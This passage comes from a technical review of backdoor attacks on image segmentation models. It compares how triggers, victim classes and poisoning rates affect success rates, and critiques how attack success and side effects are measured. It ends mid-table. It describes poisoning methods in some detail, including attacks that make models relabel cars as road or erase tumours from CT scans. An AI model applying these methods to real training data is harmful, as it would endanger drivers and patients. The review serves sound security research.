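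Zhang and colleagues varied the number of triggers in an attack that relabels a surface, pavement, as road. One trigger changed 48.6% of the victim pixels, five changed 93.2% and ten changed 94.9%. They attribute the increase to coverage, because several triggers reach more of a long pavement than one does. The total area of the triggers grew too, but area alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. When they varied the width of the triggers fivefold, and so their area 25-fold, the rate stayed between 91% and 93%. In attacks on cars, however, going from one trigger to five lowered the success rate by about three percentage points, both for car to person and for car to road.

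Despite this result, one small trigger can control a large region. Lan and colleagues relabelled 93.5% of pavement pixels as road with one Hello Kitty trigger, at a lower poisoning rate of 15%. Their trigger was about 5% of the image's width, whereas Zhang and colleagues' pavement triggers were at most 2.5%. How many pixels a single trigger can control evidently depends on its design and on the network, and the size of the victim region doesn't set a general limit.

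### Common victims and rare ones

The choice of victim class made a larger difference than anything else Zhang and colleagues varied. The table gives the share of each class's pixels that the model labeled as road. Lan and colleagues used DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes with a 15% poisoning rate, and Zhang and colleagues used ConvNeXt-T on BDD100K with a 20% rate.

| Victim class | Lan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
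|---|---|---|
| Car | 82% | 94% |
| Bicycle | not tested | 80% |
| Bus | not tested | 79% |
| Person | 75% | 75% |
| Truck | not tested | 73% |
| Rider | 64% | 41% |
| Motorcycle | not tested | 41% |
| Train | not tested | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on trains to their rarity in the dataset. The model learns nothing about trains from a triggered image that contains no train, since none of that image's labels change. If one image in 200 showed a train, an attacker who poisoned 1,400 images at random would produce only seven useful examples. In a 7,000-image training set, the nominal poisoning rate would be 20%, but only 0.1% of the images would contribute to this attack.

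An attacker can get around this by poisoning only images that contain the victim, as *ConSeg* does. *ConSeg* reports that 94.5% of rider pixels were classified as road on Cityscapes at 10% poisoning, far more than in either column above. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the selection of images may not account for the whole gap.

Region size explains the table less well. Riders and motorcycles are small and had low rates, but bicycles are also small and reached 80%. Trains fill a large part of the picture, yet they had the lowest rate of all.

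Zhang and colleagues also propose similarity between classes as an explanation. They average a network's internal features over all pixels of each class and measure how different two classes are by the Euclidean distance between their averages. By this measure, car and road are the second-closest pair in ConvNeXt-T. Among the eight victims in the table, the attack's success rate tended to be higher for classes closer to road. But the victims also differ in frequency, so this pattern doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of frequency.

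Comparing different targets for the same victim class is a fairer test. When Zhang and colleagues turned cars into eleven different background classes, the rates ranged only from 90.6% for wall to 94.3% for road, with 92.5% for sky. Lan and colleagues' results don't follow similarity closely either. Buses and trucks look much alike, yet only 75% of bus pixels became truck, while 86% of truck pixels became building. Sky pixels became road (83%) about as often as car pixels did. Once the victim is common enough, the target seems to matter little. Victim frequency is therefore the better-supported explanation, although neither group tested it directly, for instance by removing most of the cars from a dataset and repeating the attack.

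### A natural object as the trigger

The weak effect of the target class fits poorly with the theory behind *ConSeg*. *ConSeg* argues that a segmentation model learns which things go together, such as cars with roads, and that relabelling a victim breaks these patterns. If a rider becomes "road", the training mask has road in a place and shape where it doesn't normally occur. In this account, the thousands of correct examples in the training data make the false label harder to learn.

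The attack is designed to make the false label fit its surroundings. The researchers cut an object, such as a motorcycle, out of one training image and paste it into others as the trigger, adding its correct labels to their masks. They relabel the victim region as the target class. Then they find the five classes that most often occur with the target and assign each one to four randomly chosen pixels inside the victim region. If the target is road, these classes include pavement and car. This last step changes the labels of 20 pixels out of 65,536, far fewer than the 50,000 random labels in the Influencer attack.

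The table shows the average of the published success rates for six combinations of network and backbone at 10% poisoning. The researchers implemented all three attacks themselves. "Plain relabelling" is the 2021 attack by Li and colleagues, with a natural object as the trigger.

| Dataset | Plain relabelling | Influencer attack | *ConSeg* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 84% | 99% | 98% |
| BDD100K | 81% | 88% | 98% |
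| PASCAL VOC | 86% | 96% | 98% |

A natural object can therefore work about as well as a conspicuous cartoon. But the table also weakens the claim that simple attacks fail, since plain relabelling changed more than 80% of the victim pixels on average with no special treatment of context.

The effect of the 20 pixels is harder to judge, because the attacks in the table may also differ in their trigger objects. In a separate comparison that changed only those pixels, adding them raised the success rate on every network tested. The gain grew with the number of co-occurring classes, reaching nearly nine points with all five. This is decent evidence that the extra labels help, but weaker evidence for the proposed reason. If contradictions with context were a serious obstacle, implausible targets should be much harder to reach than plausible ones, yet every victim-target pair tested in *ConSeg*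 exceeded 96%.

The researchers also claim that the trigger's position doesn't matter, and report rates of 94% to 99% after moving it by 155 to 293 pixels. They measured these distances from the trigger's position during training, not from the victim, so a trigger could move 200 pixels and end up beside a rider. Some of the test sets were also tiny, with only two suitable images at 230 pixels. Changing the surface under the trigger tests robustness better. The rate was 89% with the motorcycle on a road and 96% with it on a building, although in training it had appeared only in unlabelled areas.

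### Clean pixels in the training loss

Segmentation models usually learn from a loss averaged over pixels, which seems to put the attacker at a disadvantage. In a classifier, poisoning 1% of the images makes 1% of the labels false. In segmentation, if cars cover 7% of the average street scene and the attacker relabels the cars in 1% of the images, only 0.07% of the pixel labels are false. For the tumour in the CT slice, the same poisoning rate would make about 0.004% of the labels false.

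Most of the clean pixels are consistent with the backdoor. A sky pixel labelled "sky" fits the rule that cars become road when the Hello Kitty trigger is present, and so does a car labelled "car" in an image without the trigger. The clean pixels mainly reduce the backdoor's share of each training step. Experiments are needed to show whether that is enough to stop the model from learning the backdoor.

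*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (December 2025) reports the most complete failure. The researchers further trained SAM 2 on videos in which 5% of the material had a solid square in the bottom right corner, as in BadNets, and was labeled with an empty mask. When the user's prompt was a point, the attack succeeded on 3.5% of frames in the DAVIS dataset, but a clean model also produced an empty mask on 2.1%. The success rate was zero on DAVIS with a box or mask prompt, and on a second dataset, LVOS, with every kind of prompt. Three other triggers borrowed from image attacks, two of them nearly invisible, succeeded at most 4% of the time.

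To find out why, the researchers compared gradients, the directions in which training pushes a model's weights, for pairs of clean and triggered frames. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two gradients in SAM 2's image encoder, which turns a frame into internal features. A value of 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. With the BadNets-style attack, the mean was 0.29, and only 5% of pairs had a negative value. The model's attention also stayed on the real object rather than the trigger. The researchers conclude that the encoder still processed clean and triggered frames similarly, so the later stages had no separate signal to act on.

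Their own attack, BadVSFM, creates that signal first by training the encoder to give every triggered frame the same fixed features. It then trains the decoder, which draws the mask, to produce an empty mask from those features. The success rate for point prompts rose to 93% with the same square as the trigger. The mean gradient similarity was −0.21, and 95% of pairs were negative. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the researchers built the attack to push clean and triggered frames apart, and the gradients mostly confirm that it did.

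BadVSFM averages the loss over triggered frames and clean frames separately and then adds the two averages, so the 5% of frames that are triggered count about as much as all the others. With the loss balanced this way, training only the decoder gave a success rate of 3.9%, while training only the encoder gave 94.4%. The small share of poisoned data was therefore probably not the only problem. For this model, the main obstacle was getting the trigger into the internal features.

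The 3.5% depends on a strict test and a short training run, so it is not a general figure for segmentation. The test counts a frame as a success only if the predicted mask is completely empty. A mask that shrinks to a few stray pixels counts as a failure, though a pixel-based measure would score it close to 100%. The attack also had to change an extensively trained model in only five passes through the data at a low learning rate. The 93% comes from an attacker who controls the training rather than only supplying data.

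BadVSFM worked with the trigger in any corner, in the centre or at a random position, which is unsurprising when the target mask is the same for every frame.

### Compared with classifiers

The classification results described earlier look much stronger at low poisoning rates. The table puts some of them beside the segmentation attacks.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, Chen and colleagues | below 0.01% | over 90% | images |
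| Chest X-ray classifier, Tamang | 1% | 98.9% | images |
| Car to road, DeepLabV3, Lan and colleagues | 1% | 27.7% | pixels |
| The same with random labels | 1% | 66.9% | pixels |
| The same with random labels, SegFormer | 1% | 89.1% | pixels |
| Car to road, ConvNeXt-T, Zhang and colleagues | 5% | 87.9% | pixels |
| Empty mask, SAM 2, BadNets-style | 5% | 0–3.5% | video frames |

These numbers suggest that the simplest classification attack, a small patch with changed labels, often works poorly on a segmentation model at poisoning rates that thoroughly compromise some classifiers. They don't establish how much of the gap comes from the spatial output, because the triggers and the units of measurement also differ. The X-ray trigger covered about twice as large a share of its image as Hello Kitty does in a street scene. A pixel rate of 28% might mean that 28% of the cars vanish completely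 or that every car loses about a quarter of its area, and neither is equivalent to a classifier that gives the wrong answer for 28% of images.

Results for a single attack also vary widely within segmentation. Li and colleagues used a black line to change 78–83% of person pixels in everyday scenes, with nearly 20% of the training images poisoned. With 5% poisoned, Lan and colleagues used the line to change 35% of car pixels in Cityscapes, and Zhang and colleagues got 18% on BDD100K. These results differ by as much as many segmentation results differ from classification results. Classifiers aren't always easy targets either. Turner and colleagues got weak results when the poisoned images were correctly labelled.

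The number of poisoned images doesn't explain the differences between these results. One per cent of Cityscapes is about 30 images, fewer than the 47 X-rays or the 50 or so faces, so by number of images the street scenes look less resistant. But on PASCAL VOC, where Lan and colleagues used a trigger 15 pixels wide to make the model label people as background, about 320 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 24%. About 530 gave 75%, and 740 gave 93%.

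Benchmarks such as BackdoorBench let researchers compare attacks on classifiers, but they don't include a matching segmentation task. A direct test would train a classifier and a segmentation model on the same street scenes, with the same trigger in the same positions and the same number of poisoned images containing cars. When the trigger is present, the classifier would learn to output "no car" and the segmentation model would learn to label the cars as road. Evaluators could score both attacks per image, counting a segmentation attack as successful when, say, 90% of the car pixels have changed. None of the four segmentation studies trained a classifier alongside its segmentation models.

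## Measuring attack success in pixels

Most of the success rates in the last two sections are shares of pixels. Researchers call any such share the attack success rate (ASR), but they differ in which pixels they count, what total they divide by, and how they combine results across images. These choices alone can turn a rate of 100% into one below 1%.

### What researchers divide by what

Lan and colleagues give the main definition. They add the trigger to every test image and compute

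ASR = victim pixels labelled as the target class ÷ all victim pixels

In their attack on cars, the victim pixels are those that belong to a car in the reference mask. A car pixel counts as a success only if the model labels it as road. A car pixel labelled as building still counts in the denominator. Images without cars add nothing to the numerator or the denominator. *FIBA* (2021) uses the same measure for kidney scans, dividing the number of tumour pixels that the model labels as organ by the total number of tumour pixels.

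Li and colleagues define ASR as the pixel accuracy on objects whose labels the attacker has changed. For their attack on people, this is the same fraction, the person pixels that the model labels as palm divided by all person pixels. In their attack that relabels everything as wall, real walls keep their label, so the definition should exclude them. But Li and colleagues treat the ASR for this attack as identical to the accuracy over all pixels, including the walls. Correctly recognised walls therefore raise the ASR even for an unpoisoned model, which probably explains most of the 15–17% that the unpoisoned models scored. A classifier's ASR has the same fault if the target class is "bird" and the test images include birds.

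Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, use a much broader measure for aerial and satellite images. Their attack relabels each class as the next one in the list, and the last class as the first. They define ASR as the share of all pixels in the triggered images that the model gets wrong, whichever wrong class it predicts. This measure can't distinguish a model that has learned the attacker's mask from one that is wrong in other ways. Vaihingen, one of their two segmentation datasets, has six classes, so a model that labelled each pixel at random would be wrong 83% of the time, and their attack scored 85–87%. The models probably did learn the shifted labels, since the attackers trained them on those labels, but the share of pixels that received the next class in the list would have been much better evidence.

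Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, report two different quantities as ASR. They attacked models that label satellite images, some of which use near-infrared light as well as colour. In one attack, a black line or square makes the model label foliage as building, and the ASR is the usual fraction of foliage pixels labelled as building. In the other, the "texture" attack, they covered the buildings in some training images with a picture of foliage but left the labels unchanged, to teach the model to label this foliage as building. At test time they pasted foliage at random places in images, and the ASR is the fraction of pasted pixels that the model labels as building.

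The two attacks have similar rates, 92–94% for the line and 89–91% for the texture. But the line's rate measures how much of the real foliage in a scene changes class, while the texture's rate measures only foliage the attacker pasted in. Some of that pasted foliage may also cover real buildings, where "building" was the correct label before the change.

Measuring an attack that adds a false object requires another denominator. For the attack that makes cars appear on an empty road, *RePAIR* divides by only the road pixels inside the region where the attacker wants the car. If the false car should cover 10,000 of the 170,000 road pixels in a picture, dividing by all 170,000 would give a perfect attack a score of about 6%.

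| Source | Counted as a success | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Car pixels labelled road | All car pixels |
| *FIBA* | Tumour pixels labelled organ | All tumour pixels |
| Li and colleagues, people only | Person pixels labelled palm | All person pixels |
| Li and colleagues, every class | Pixels labelled wall | All pixels |
| Dräger and colleagues | Pixels with any wrong label | All pixels |
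| Bishoff and colleagues, line or square | Foliage pixels labelled building | All foliage pixels |
| Bishoff and colleagues, texture | Pasted pixels labelled building | All pasted pixels |
| *RePAIR*, invented cars | Road pixels in the region labelled car | All road pixels in the region |

*ConSeg* can't go in the table, because it describes its ASR only as the "proportion of pixels successfully manipulated" and doesn't name the total.

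The choice of denominator greatly changes the score for the earlier CT slice, which has 512 by 512 pixels and a tumour of 1,000 pixels. If a backdoor relabels the whole tumour as liver and the model makes no other errors, the victim-pixel ASR is 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100%. Dräger and colleagues' measure, which divides by all pixels, gives the same mask 1,000 ÷ 262,144 = 0.38%. Cropping the slice to 128 by 128 pixels around the tumour before evaluation raises that score to 6.1%, although the model's behaviour is unchanged. Dividing by all pixels makes sense for an attack on every pixel, but it gives a low score to a perfect attack on a tumour.

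### Large tumours and small ones

Even with the denominator fixed, evaluators have to combine results from many images. Suppose a test set has five slices with one tumour each. The largest tumour has 10,000 pixels, and the backdoor relabels 9,500 of them. The other four tumours have 500 pixels each, and the backdoor relabels none of them.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all tumour pixels | 9,500 ÷ 12,000 | 79% |
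| Average the rates of the five slices | (95% + 0% + 0% + 0% + 0%) ÷ 5 | 19% |
| Count tumours that lose at least half their pixels | 1 ÷ 5 | 20% |

If the large tumour survived and the four small ones vanished, the pooled rate would be 17% and the other two would be 80%.

None of these rules is wrong, but a reader who sees only "ASR 79%" will probably assume the attack works on most tumours. Lan and colleagues' formula, read literally, pools all the pixels in the test set, and a pooled rate mainly describes the largest victim objects. In a street scene these are the nearest cars, since a car 10 metres from the camera covers about 25 times as many pixels as the same car at 50 metres.

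Pooling across classes can hide failures in the same way. Zhang and colleagues changed 94% of car pixels to road but only 1% of train pixels. In a dataset with 50 car pixels for every train pixel, the pooled rate for the two classes would be 92%.

An evaluator who averages by image has to leave out any image without a victim, because its rate is zero divided by zero. Averaging by image also gives the top and bottom slices of a tumour in a CT scan as much weight as a middle slice, even though they may contain only a few of the tumour's pixels. Averaging by tumour or by patient avoids this second problem.

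The pooling rule can also change the meaning of a familiar score. Bishoff and colleagues describe their mean IoU as an average over classes and then over images, but their footnote gives software settings that pool every pixel of every class. With those settings, each wrong pixel counts twice in the union, once for the class it should have had and once for the class it received. If a is the share of pixels with the correct label, then

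pooled IoU = a ÷ (2 − a).

Their unpoisoned near-infrared model has a pixel accuracy of 0.862, which gives 0.757, exactly the "mean IoU" they report. The ordinary average over the model's five named classes would be 0.81. The pooled figure therefore adds no information beyond the pixel accuracy, and it can't reveal the failure of a small class, which is the main thing mean IoU is used for.

### Overlap with the true mask and with the attacker's mask

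Segmentation researchers already measure overlap, so they could also use it to judge an attack. Suppose the backdoor relabels 600 of the tumour's 1,000 pixels as liver and the model marks no tumour anywhere else. The ASR is 60%. The predicted tumour is the remaining 400 pixels, so its IoU with the true mask is 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.40 and its Dice score is 800 ÷ 1,400 = 0.57.

In this simple case the IoU equals 1 minus the ASR, but this may not hold when the model makes other errors. If the model also marks 200 pixels of healthy liver as tumour, the IoU falls to 0.33 and the Dice score to 0.50, while the ASR is still 60%. If the 600 pixels become background instead of liver, the overlap scores stay at 0.40 and 0.57, but the ASR is zero. Overlap with the true mask therefore measures the damage from the model's errors, while the ASR measures the share of victim pixels that the model assigned to the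 attacker's chosen class.

An evaluator can instead compare the output with the mask the attacker wanted, in which case a high score means the attack worked. The name of a metric isn't a reliable guide to which mask the researchers used. Li and colleagues report an "mIOU-A", the mean IoU on attacked images. In their attack that makes the model output one road scene for every picture, it rises from 4.0% for an unpoisoned DeepLabv3 to 78.5% for the backdoored one, so they evidently scored the output against the attacker's mask. Bishoff and colleagues take the name from Li and colleagues, but in their line attack on the near-infrared model, the score falls from 0.834 on clean images to 0.687 on triggered ones, even though the attack changes 92% of the foliage. An output that close to the attacker's mask should score well against it, so they seem to have used the true mask.

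Mean overlap with the attacker's mask (mIOU-A) is also a poor measure of an attack on a single class. In Li and colleagues' person-to-palm attack on DeepLabv3, the backdoor raised the ASR from 0% to 77.9%, but mIOU-A rose only from 26.0% to 26.2%. ADE20K's standard benchmark has 150 classes, so if the mean covers all of them, a perfect score on palm adds at most two-thirds of a percentage point, and small changes in the other classes can easily hide that gain.

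Measuring IoU on the target class alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the liver around the tumour has 30,000 healthy pixels, and the attacker's mask, which labels the tumour as liver too, has 31,000 liver pixels. A model that is unaffected by the trigger and labels every pixel correctly has an IoU of 30,000 ÷ 31,000 = 0.97 with the attacker's liver mask. A completely successful attack would score 1, which is only 0.03 higher.

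Dice on the victim class works no better, because the attacker's mask contains no tumour. If the attack succeeds completely, the predicted mask contains none either, and the Dice score is zero divided by zero, so the result depends on how the software handles empty masks. If a single tumour pixel remains, the score is 0, the same as when all 1,000 remain. Suppose an attack erases the whole tumour in nine patients and leaves one pixel in the tenth. The mean Dice is 0.9 if the evaluator gives two empty masks a score of 1, and 0 if the evaluator scores them as 0 or drops them.

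The share of tumour pixels relabelled as liver has neither problem. It rises steadily from 0% to 100% as the tumour disappears from the prediction, and it is defined whenever the patient has a tumour. It needs a second measure for everything outside the tumour, such as the non-victim mIoU.

### What an unpoisoned model gets wrong

A segmentation model without a backdoor already makes some of the errors an attacker wants. When Lan and colleagues tested an unpoisoned DeepLabV3 on triggered street scenes, it labelled 0.13% of car pixels as road, which is negligible compared with the 27.65% for their weakest attack. However, in Jiao and colleagues' experiments with colour and thermal cameras, the unpoisoned model labelled 9.0% of the triggered car's pixels as the target class.

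The rate could be far higher between a tumour and the organ around it. In the earlier example, the model found 600 of the tumour's 1,000 pixels. If it labelled the other 400 as liver, its ASR was 40% before any poisoning. A paper that reported only an ASR of 60% for the backdoored version would greatly exaggerate the backdoor's effect.

One way to correct for this is to ask what share of the pixels that an unpoisoned model would not have given the attacker the backdoor adds:

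(ASR with backdoor − ASR without) ÷ (1 − ASR without)

For rates of 60% and 40%, the corrected rate is 0.20 ÷ 0.60 = 33%. For Lan and colleagues' weakest attack it is 27.6%, almost the same as the raw figure. The correction assumes that the backdoored model still makes the same errors as the unpoisoned one, so it should accompany the two raw rates.

The baseline also depends on the size of the victim, because ordinary errors tend to occur along outlines. If a model draws every tumour one pixel too small all round, a round tumour of 10,000 pixels loses 3.5% of its area and one of 500 pixels loses about 15%. The evaluator therefore has to measure the unpoisoned model on the same images as the backdoored model and combine the results by the same rule. These images should carry the trigger, because the trigger itself may disturb a model. The evaluator can also run the backdoored model on the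 same images without the trigger. If it relabels the tumour there too, the poisoning has simply made it bad at finding tumours.

Dräger and colleagues don't report the ASR of their unpoisoned models, which matters a great deal because they count any wrong pixel as a success. A BadNets-style patch scored between 9% and 24% on their segmentation models, and they conclude that it poses only a limited threat. Much of that score may be ordinary error, and the patch may have had almost no effect on some of the models. The unpoisoned models had mean F1 scores (equivalent to Dice) of 77–83% across the classes, so they did make mistakes, though an F1 score can't be converted into a share of wrong pixels. Readers can estimate the baseline for the image classifiers in the same study. An unpoisoned AlexNet labelled 90.2% of clean land-use images correctly, so its ASR under the same definition would be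 about 10%.

Defences also need to be compared with the clean model's ASR. In six of the eight attacks that *RePAIR* tested on SegFormer, the defence lowered the ASR to 0.00%. A clean model would probably mislabel at least a few car pixels as road, as Lan and colleagues' clean model did. Without the clean SegFormer's ASR, readers can't tell whether the defence restored normal behaviour or made the model slightly too likely to label pixels as car.

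### Ninety per cent of pixels and ninety per cent of images

If a backdoored classifier has an ASR of 90%, the attack worked completely on 90 of every 100 triggered images. A pixel rate of 90% is ambiguous, like the car rates earlier. It could mean that the model missed 90% of each tumour's area, or that it missed 90 out of 100 equal-sized tumours entirely. In the first case, the model still marks part of every patient's tumour.

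Some conclusions do follow from a pixel rate. Let m be the average share of pixels that the tumours lose, and let S be the proportion of tumours that lose at least a share τ. Then

(m − τ) ÷ (1 − τ) ≤ S ≤ m ÷ τ.

For m = 90%, at least 80% of the tumours must have lost half their pixels or more, but the proportion that lost 99% or more could be anything from 0% to 91%. A pixel rate of 90% is therefore usually weaker evidence that objects disappear than an image rate of 90%. The bounds hold for a pooled rate only if the tumours are all the same size. In the pooling example above, the rate was 79% although only one tumour in five had changed.

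Counting pixels also makes results look more precise than they are. If an attack works on 90 of 100 independent test images, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. If the same images contain 100,000 tumour pixels, treating each pixel as a separate trial shrinks the margin to 0.2 points. That margin is too small, because pixels in one tumour tend to change together and the evidence comes from only 100 tumours.

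Dräger and colleagues ran one of the few studies that allow the two tasks to be compared, because they count any wrong label as a success in both and poison 30% of the training data throughout. The BadNets-style patch made classifiers mislabel 93–98% of the images in AID, a large set of aerial scenes, and 42–71% in the smaller land-use set. On the two segmentation datasets, it made models mislabel 9–24% of pixels, as noted above. This supports the view that a simple patch works less well on segmentation models, and accounting for the missing baseline could only widen the gap.

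The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because AID has 5,000 training images, while the segmentation models learned from random crops of only 11 and 15 large pictures. The choice of trigger also mattered. The patch failed against the segmentation models, but when Dräger and colleagues faintly blended a second image into the coarse structure of the whole picture, the attack succeeded on 67–98% of images in classification and 83–90% of pixels in segmentation.

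### What to publish with the rate

Published results seldom show how much an attack's success varies from image to image. Lan and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of three repeated tests. Most deviations are between one and two percentage points, but one version of the attack at 1% poisoning had a mean of 13.9% and a deviation of 4.6 points. These deviations measure how stable the average is across tests, and it can be stable even if the attack always erases the same large cars and misses the same small ones.

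Bishoff and colleagues conclude that adding near-infrared to colour makes a model easier to attack. But they give one ASR for each model and trigger, with no measure of spread, so the small differences between models could easily come from chance in training. With the line as the trigger, the two combined models had ASRs of 93.2% and 93.7%, compared with 92.1% for near-infrared alone and 92.4% for colour alone. With the square, all four models were between 92.8% and 93.2%, and one of the combined models tied with near-infrared alone for the lowest ASR.

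Results can also differ between laboratories. *RePAIR* repeated Lan and colleagues' random-label attack on Cityscapes with the same pair of classes. At 10% poisoning, the attack success rate was 97.4% on DeepLabV3+, close to the 95.1% that Lan and colleagues reported for the related DeepLabV3. On SegFormer it was 28.7%, although Lan and colleagues had found that SegFormer learned the backdoor better than their convolutional networks. *RePAIR* used a much larger version of SegFormer, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this. A single rate for SegFormer is therefore not enough to judge how vulnerable the design is.

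A useful report of a pixel-level attack gives the unit, the denominator, the rule for combining images, the rate for an unpoisoned model and the spread across images. Here is an example with invented numbers: "We added the trigger to 200 slices from 50 patients with one liver tumour each. Pooled over the slices, the backdoored model labelled 88% of tumour pixels as liver, compared with 22% for an unpoisoned model on the same triggered slices. The backdoored model labelled a median of 93% of each patient's tumour pixels as liver. The share was between 71% and 99% for half of the patients, and at least 90% for 31 of the 50."

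## Measuring what else changes: clean performance, side effects and concealment

An attack on a mask should change only the victim class's pixels. If a kidney disappears along with the tumour in the CT slice, the attack success rate (ASR) is still 100%. The score on clean scans doesn't reveal the problem either, because the kidney disappears only when the trigger is present. Evaluators of segmentation attacks therefore also need to score the rest of the triggered image, which ordinary classifier tests don't do.

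### Three scores with overlapping names

**Clean mIoU** is the mean IoU on images without the trigger, measured against the true masks. **Non-victim mIoU** is the mean IoU on triggered images, measured against the true masks and excluding the victim pixels. **Attacked mIoU** is the mean IoU over all pixels of the triggered images, and its meaning depends on which mask the evaluator used as the reference.

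| Score | Lan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *RePAIR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mIoU | CBA | mIOU-B | mIoU-B |
| Non-victim mIoU | PBA | not reported | mIoU-A |
| Attacked mIoU | not reported | mIOU-A | not reported |

CBA and PBA stand for "clean benign accuracy" and "poisoned benign accuracy", although both are overlap scores. The name mIoU-A is more confusing because two papers use it for different measures. Li and colleagues evidently compare the predicted mask with the attacker's mask, so a high value means that the attack worked. *RePAIR* compares it with the true mask, leaves out the victim pixels and equates the result with PBA, so a high value means that the rest of the image is still segmented correctly, whether or not the attack worked.

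These scores can differ widely on the CT slice. Suppose the slice has 1,000 tumour pixels and 30,000 healthy liver pixels, and everything else counts as background. The means below skip any class that appears in neither mask.

| Output on the triggered slice | Attacked mIoU, attacker's mask | Attacked mIoU, true mask | Non-victim mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour becomes liver, the rest is correct | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
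| The trigger has no effect, all labels are correct | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything becomes background | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Non-victim mIoU is the same for a perfect attack and a complete failure, so it is useful only alongside an ASR.

### A two-point gap that isn't damage

Lan and colleagues report both scores for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, with cars as the victims:

| Model | Non-victim mIoU (PBA) | Clean mIoU (CBA) |
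|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 71.43 | 73.56 |
| Plain attack, 1% poisoning | 71.35 | 73.35 |
| Plain attack, 20% poisoning | 71.19 | 73.19 |
| With random labels, 20% poisoning | 70.49 | 72.49 |

The two scores in each row are averages over different classes, since PBA leaves out cars. Segmentation models usually label cars well, and removing a high-scoring class lowers the mean. Even the unpoisoned model has a gap of 2.13 points between the two scores, so the two-point gap in the third row is not evidence that the trigger harms the rest of the image. The valid comparison is down each column, where the plain attack at 20% poisoning lowered non-victim mIoU by 0.24 points and clean mIoU by 0.37 points.

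But leaving out cars can't explain the whole gap. The mean IoU over all 19 Cityscapes classes is 73.56. Even if the IoU for cars were 100, the other 18 classes would average 72.09, only 1.47 points lower. The trigger itself may account for some of the rest. If the model labels the patch as a traffic sign, for example, the IoU of that small class could fall sharply.

The published figures also appear to contain mistakes. On DeepLabV3, the clean and non-victim scores differ by exactly 2.00 points in all 18 results for the plain attack, the version with the trigger next to a car and the version with random labels. On SegFormer, the non-victim score is higher than the clean score. For the plain attack at 20% poisoning, the scores are 78.68 and 73.00, a gap of 5.68 points, but leaving out the victim class could add at most 4.06 points, even if its IoU were zero. DeepLabV3's 21 non-victim scores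 on PASCAL VOC also match its clean scores on Cityscapes to two decimal places, although the datasets and most of the poisoning rates differ. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree this closely. One appendix table also swaps the PBA and CBA labels. These non-victim scores are therefore weak evidence that the attack has no side effects.

The baseline for non-victim mIoU also has to leave out the same classes as the score it is compared with. When Lan and colleagues relabelled cars, people and pavement together, non-victim mIoU was 68.74, but the baseline of 71.43 leaves out only cars. If the three classes had an average IoU of 90 in the unpoisoned model, leaving out all three would lower that model's mean from 73.56 to 70.48 even without an attack. Clean mIoU doesn't have this problem because it always covers the same classes. For this attack it was 71.02, about two and a half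 points below the unpoisoned model's 73.56.

In the outdoor test with the printed trigger, both scores were between 88 and 90, far above the scores on Cityscapes. The outdoor scores use an unpoisoned model's output as the reference, so they measure how closely the outputs of two similar models match, including where both make the same mistake.

### One class among nineteen

Averaging over classes can also hide damage to one of them. In a 19-class dataset, if the IoU for riders falls from 60 to 50 and nothing else changes, the mean falls by only 10 ÷ 19 = 0.53 points. Under Lan and colleagues' plain attack, DeepLabV3's clean mIoU varied by 0.65 points between poisoning rates, without a steady trend. Variation of that size could hide a 12-point loss in one class.

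Even a complete failure on riders would lower the mean by only 60 ÷ 19 = 3.2 points, and small gains in other classes could offset part of that. If each of the other 18 classes gained two points, the mean would fall by 1.3 points.

Evaluators should report clean-image results separately for the victim and target classes, since the poisoned masks give the model false examples of both. For triggered images, they can run the backdoored model on the same picture with and without the trigger and count the non-victim pixels whose label changes. This count leaves out errors that the model makes in both cases and includes damage near the trigger, such as the mislabelled dog in *ConSeg*, even if that damage barely affects the mean. Evaluators should exclude the pixels under the patch or report them separately.

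### When clean performance falls

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their attacks largely preserve the model's usefulness. Their clean mIoU scores on BDD100K support this for one network much better than for the other two:

| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | DeepLabV3 | PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 60.6 | 58.9 |
| Car to person | 62.7 | 57.4 | 50.5 |
| Car to road | 63.1 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| Road to car | 62.6 | 58.7 | 49.8 |
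| Pavement to road | 62.8 | 57.4 | 49.1 |

ConvNeXt-T lost less than one point in every attack, but PSPNet lost between eight and ten in three of the four. A developer who trains only on the poisoned data has no unpoisoned model to compare with, but might still notice that PSPNet does much worse than its published results. The table gives unpoisoned scores for clean images only, so without a matching non-victim score, readers can't work out how much additional damage the trigger does.

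The losses in *RePAIR* are larger still. Its unpoisoned DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer had clean mIoU scores of 78.7 and 80.5. Over eight attacks, the backdoored versions averaged 73.3 and 75.8, but the worst fell to 63.3 and 48.3. *RePAIR* takes the averages as a sign that the attacks mainly affect the targeted classes. But these scores are for clean images, where a backdoor is supposed to have no effect. The SegFormer that lost 32 points would probably fail a routine check, while the best backdoored models scored about as well as the unpoisoned ones.

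When Lan and colleagues enlarged their Hello Kitty trigger from 55 to 105 pixels and let it overlap several objects where necessary, clean mIoU fell by 5.1 points and non-victim mIoU by 6.1. Most of the loss therefore appeared even in images without the trigger.

### How closely the triggered image resembles the original

An attacker also wants the poisoned examples to go unnoticed. Researchers usually measure this by comparing each triggered image with its original, using one or more of these scores:

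- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 10 log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE) for ordinary 8-bit images, where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel values. It is in decibels, and higher means more similar.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and identical images score 1.
- **LPIPS** (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from the two images, and identical images score 0.

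Zhang and colleagues give all three for their own attacks and three earlier ones:

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
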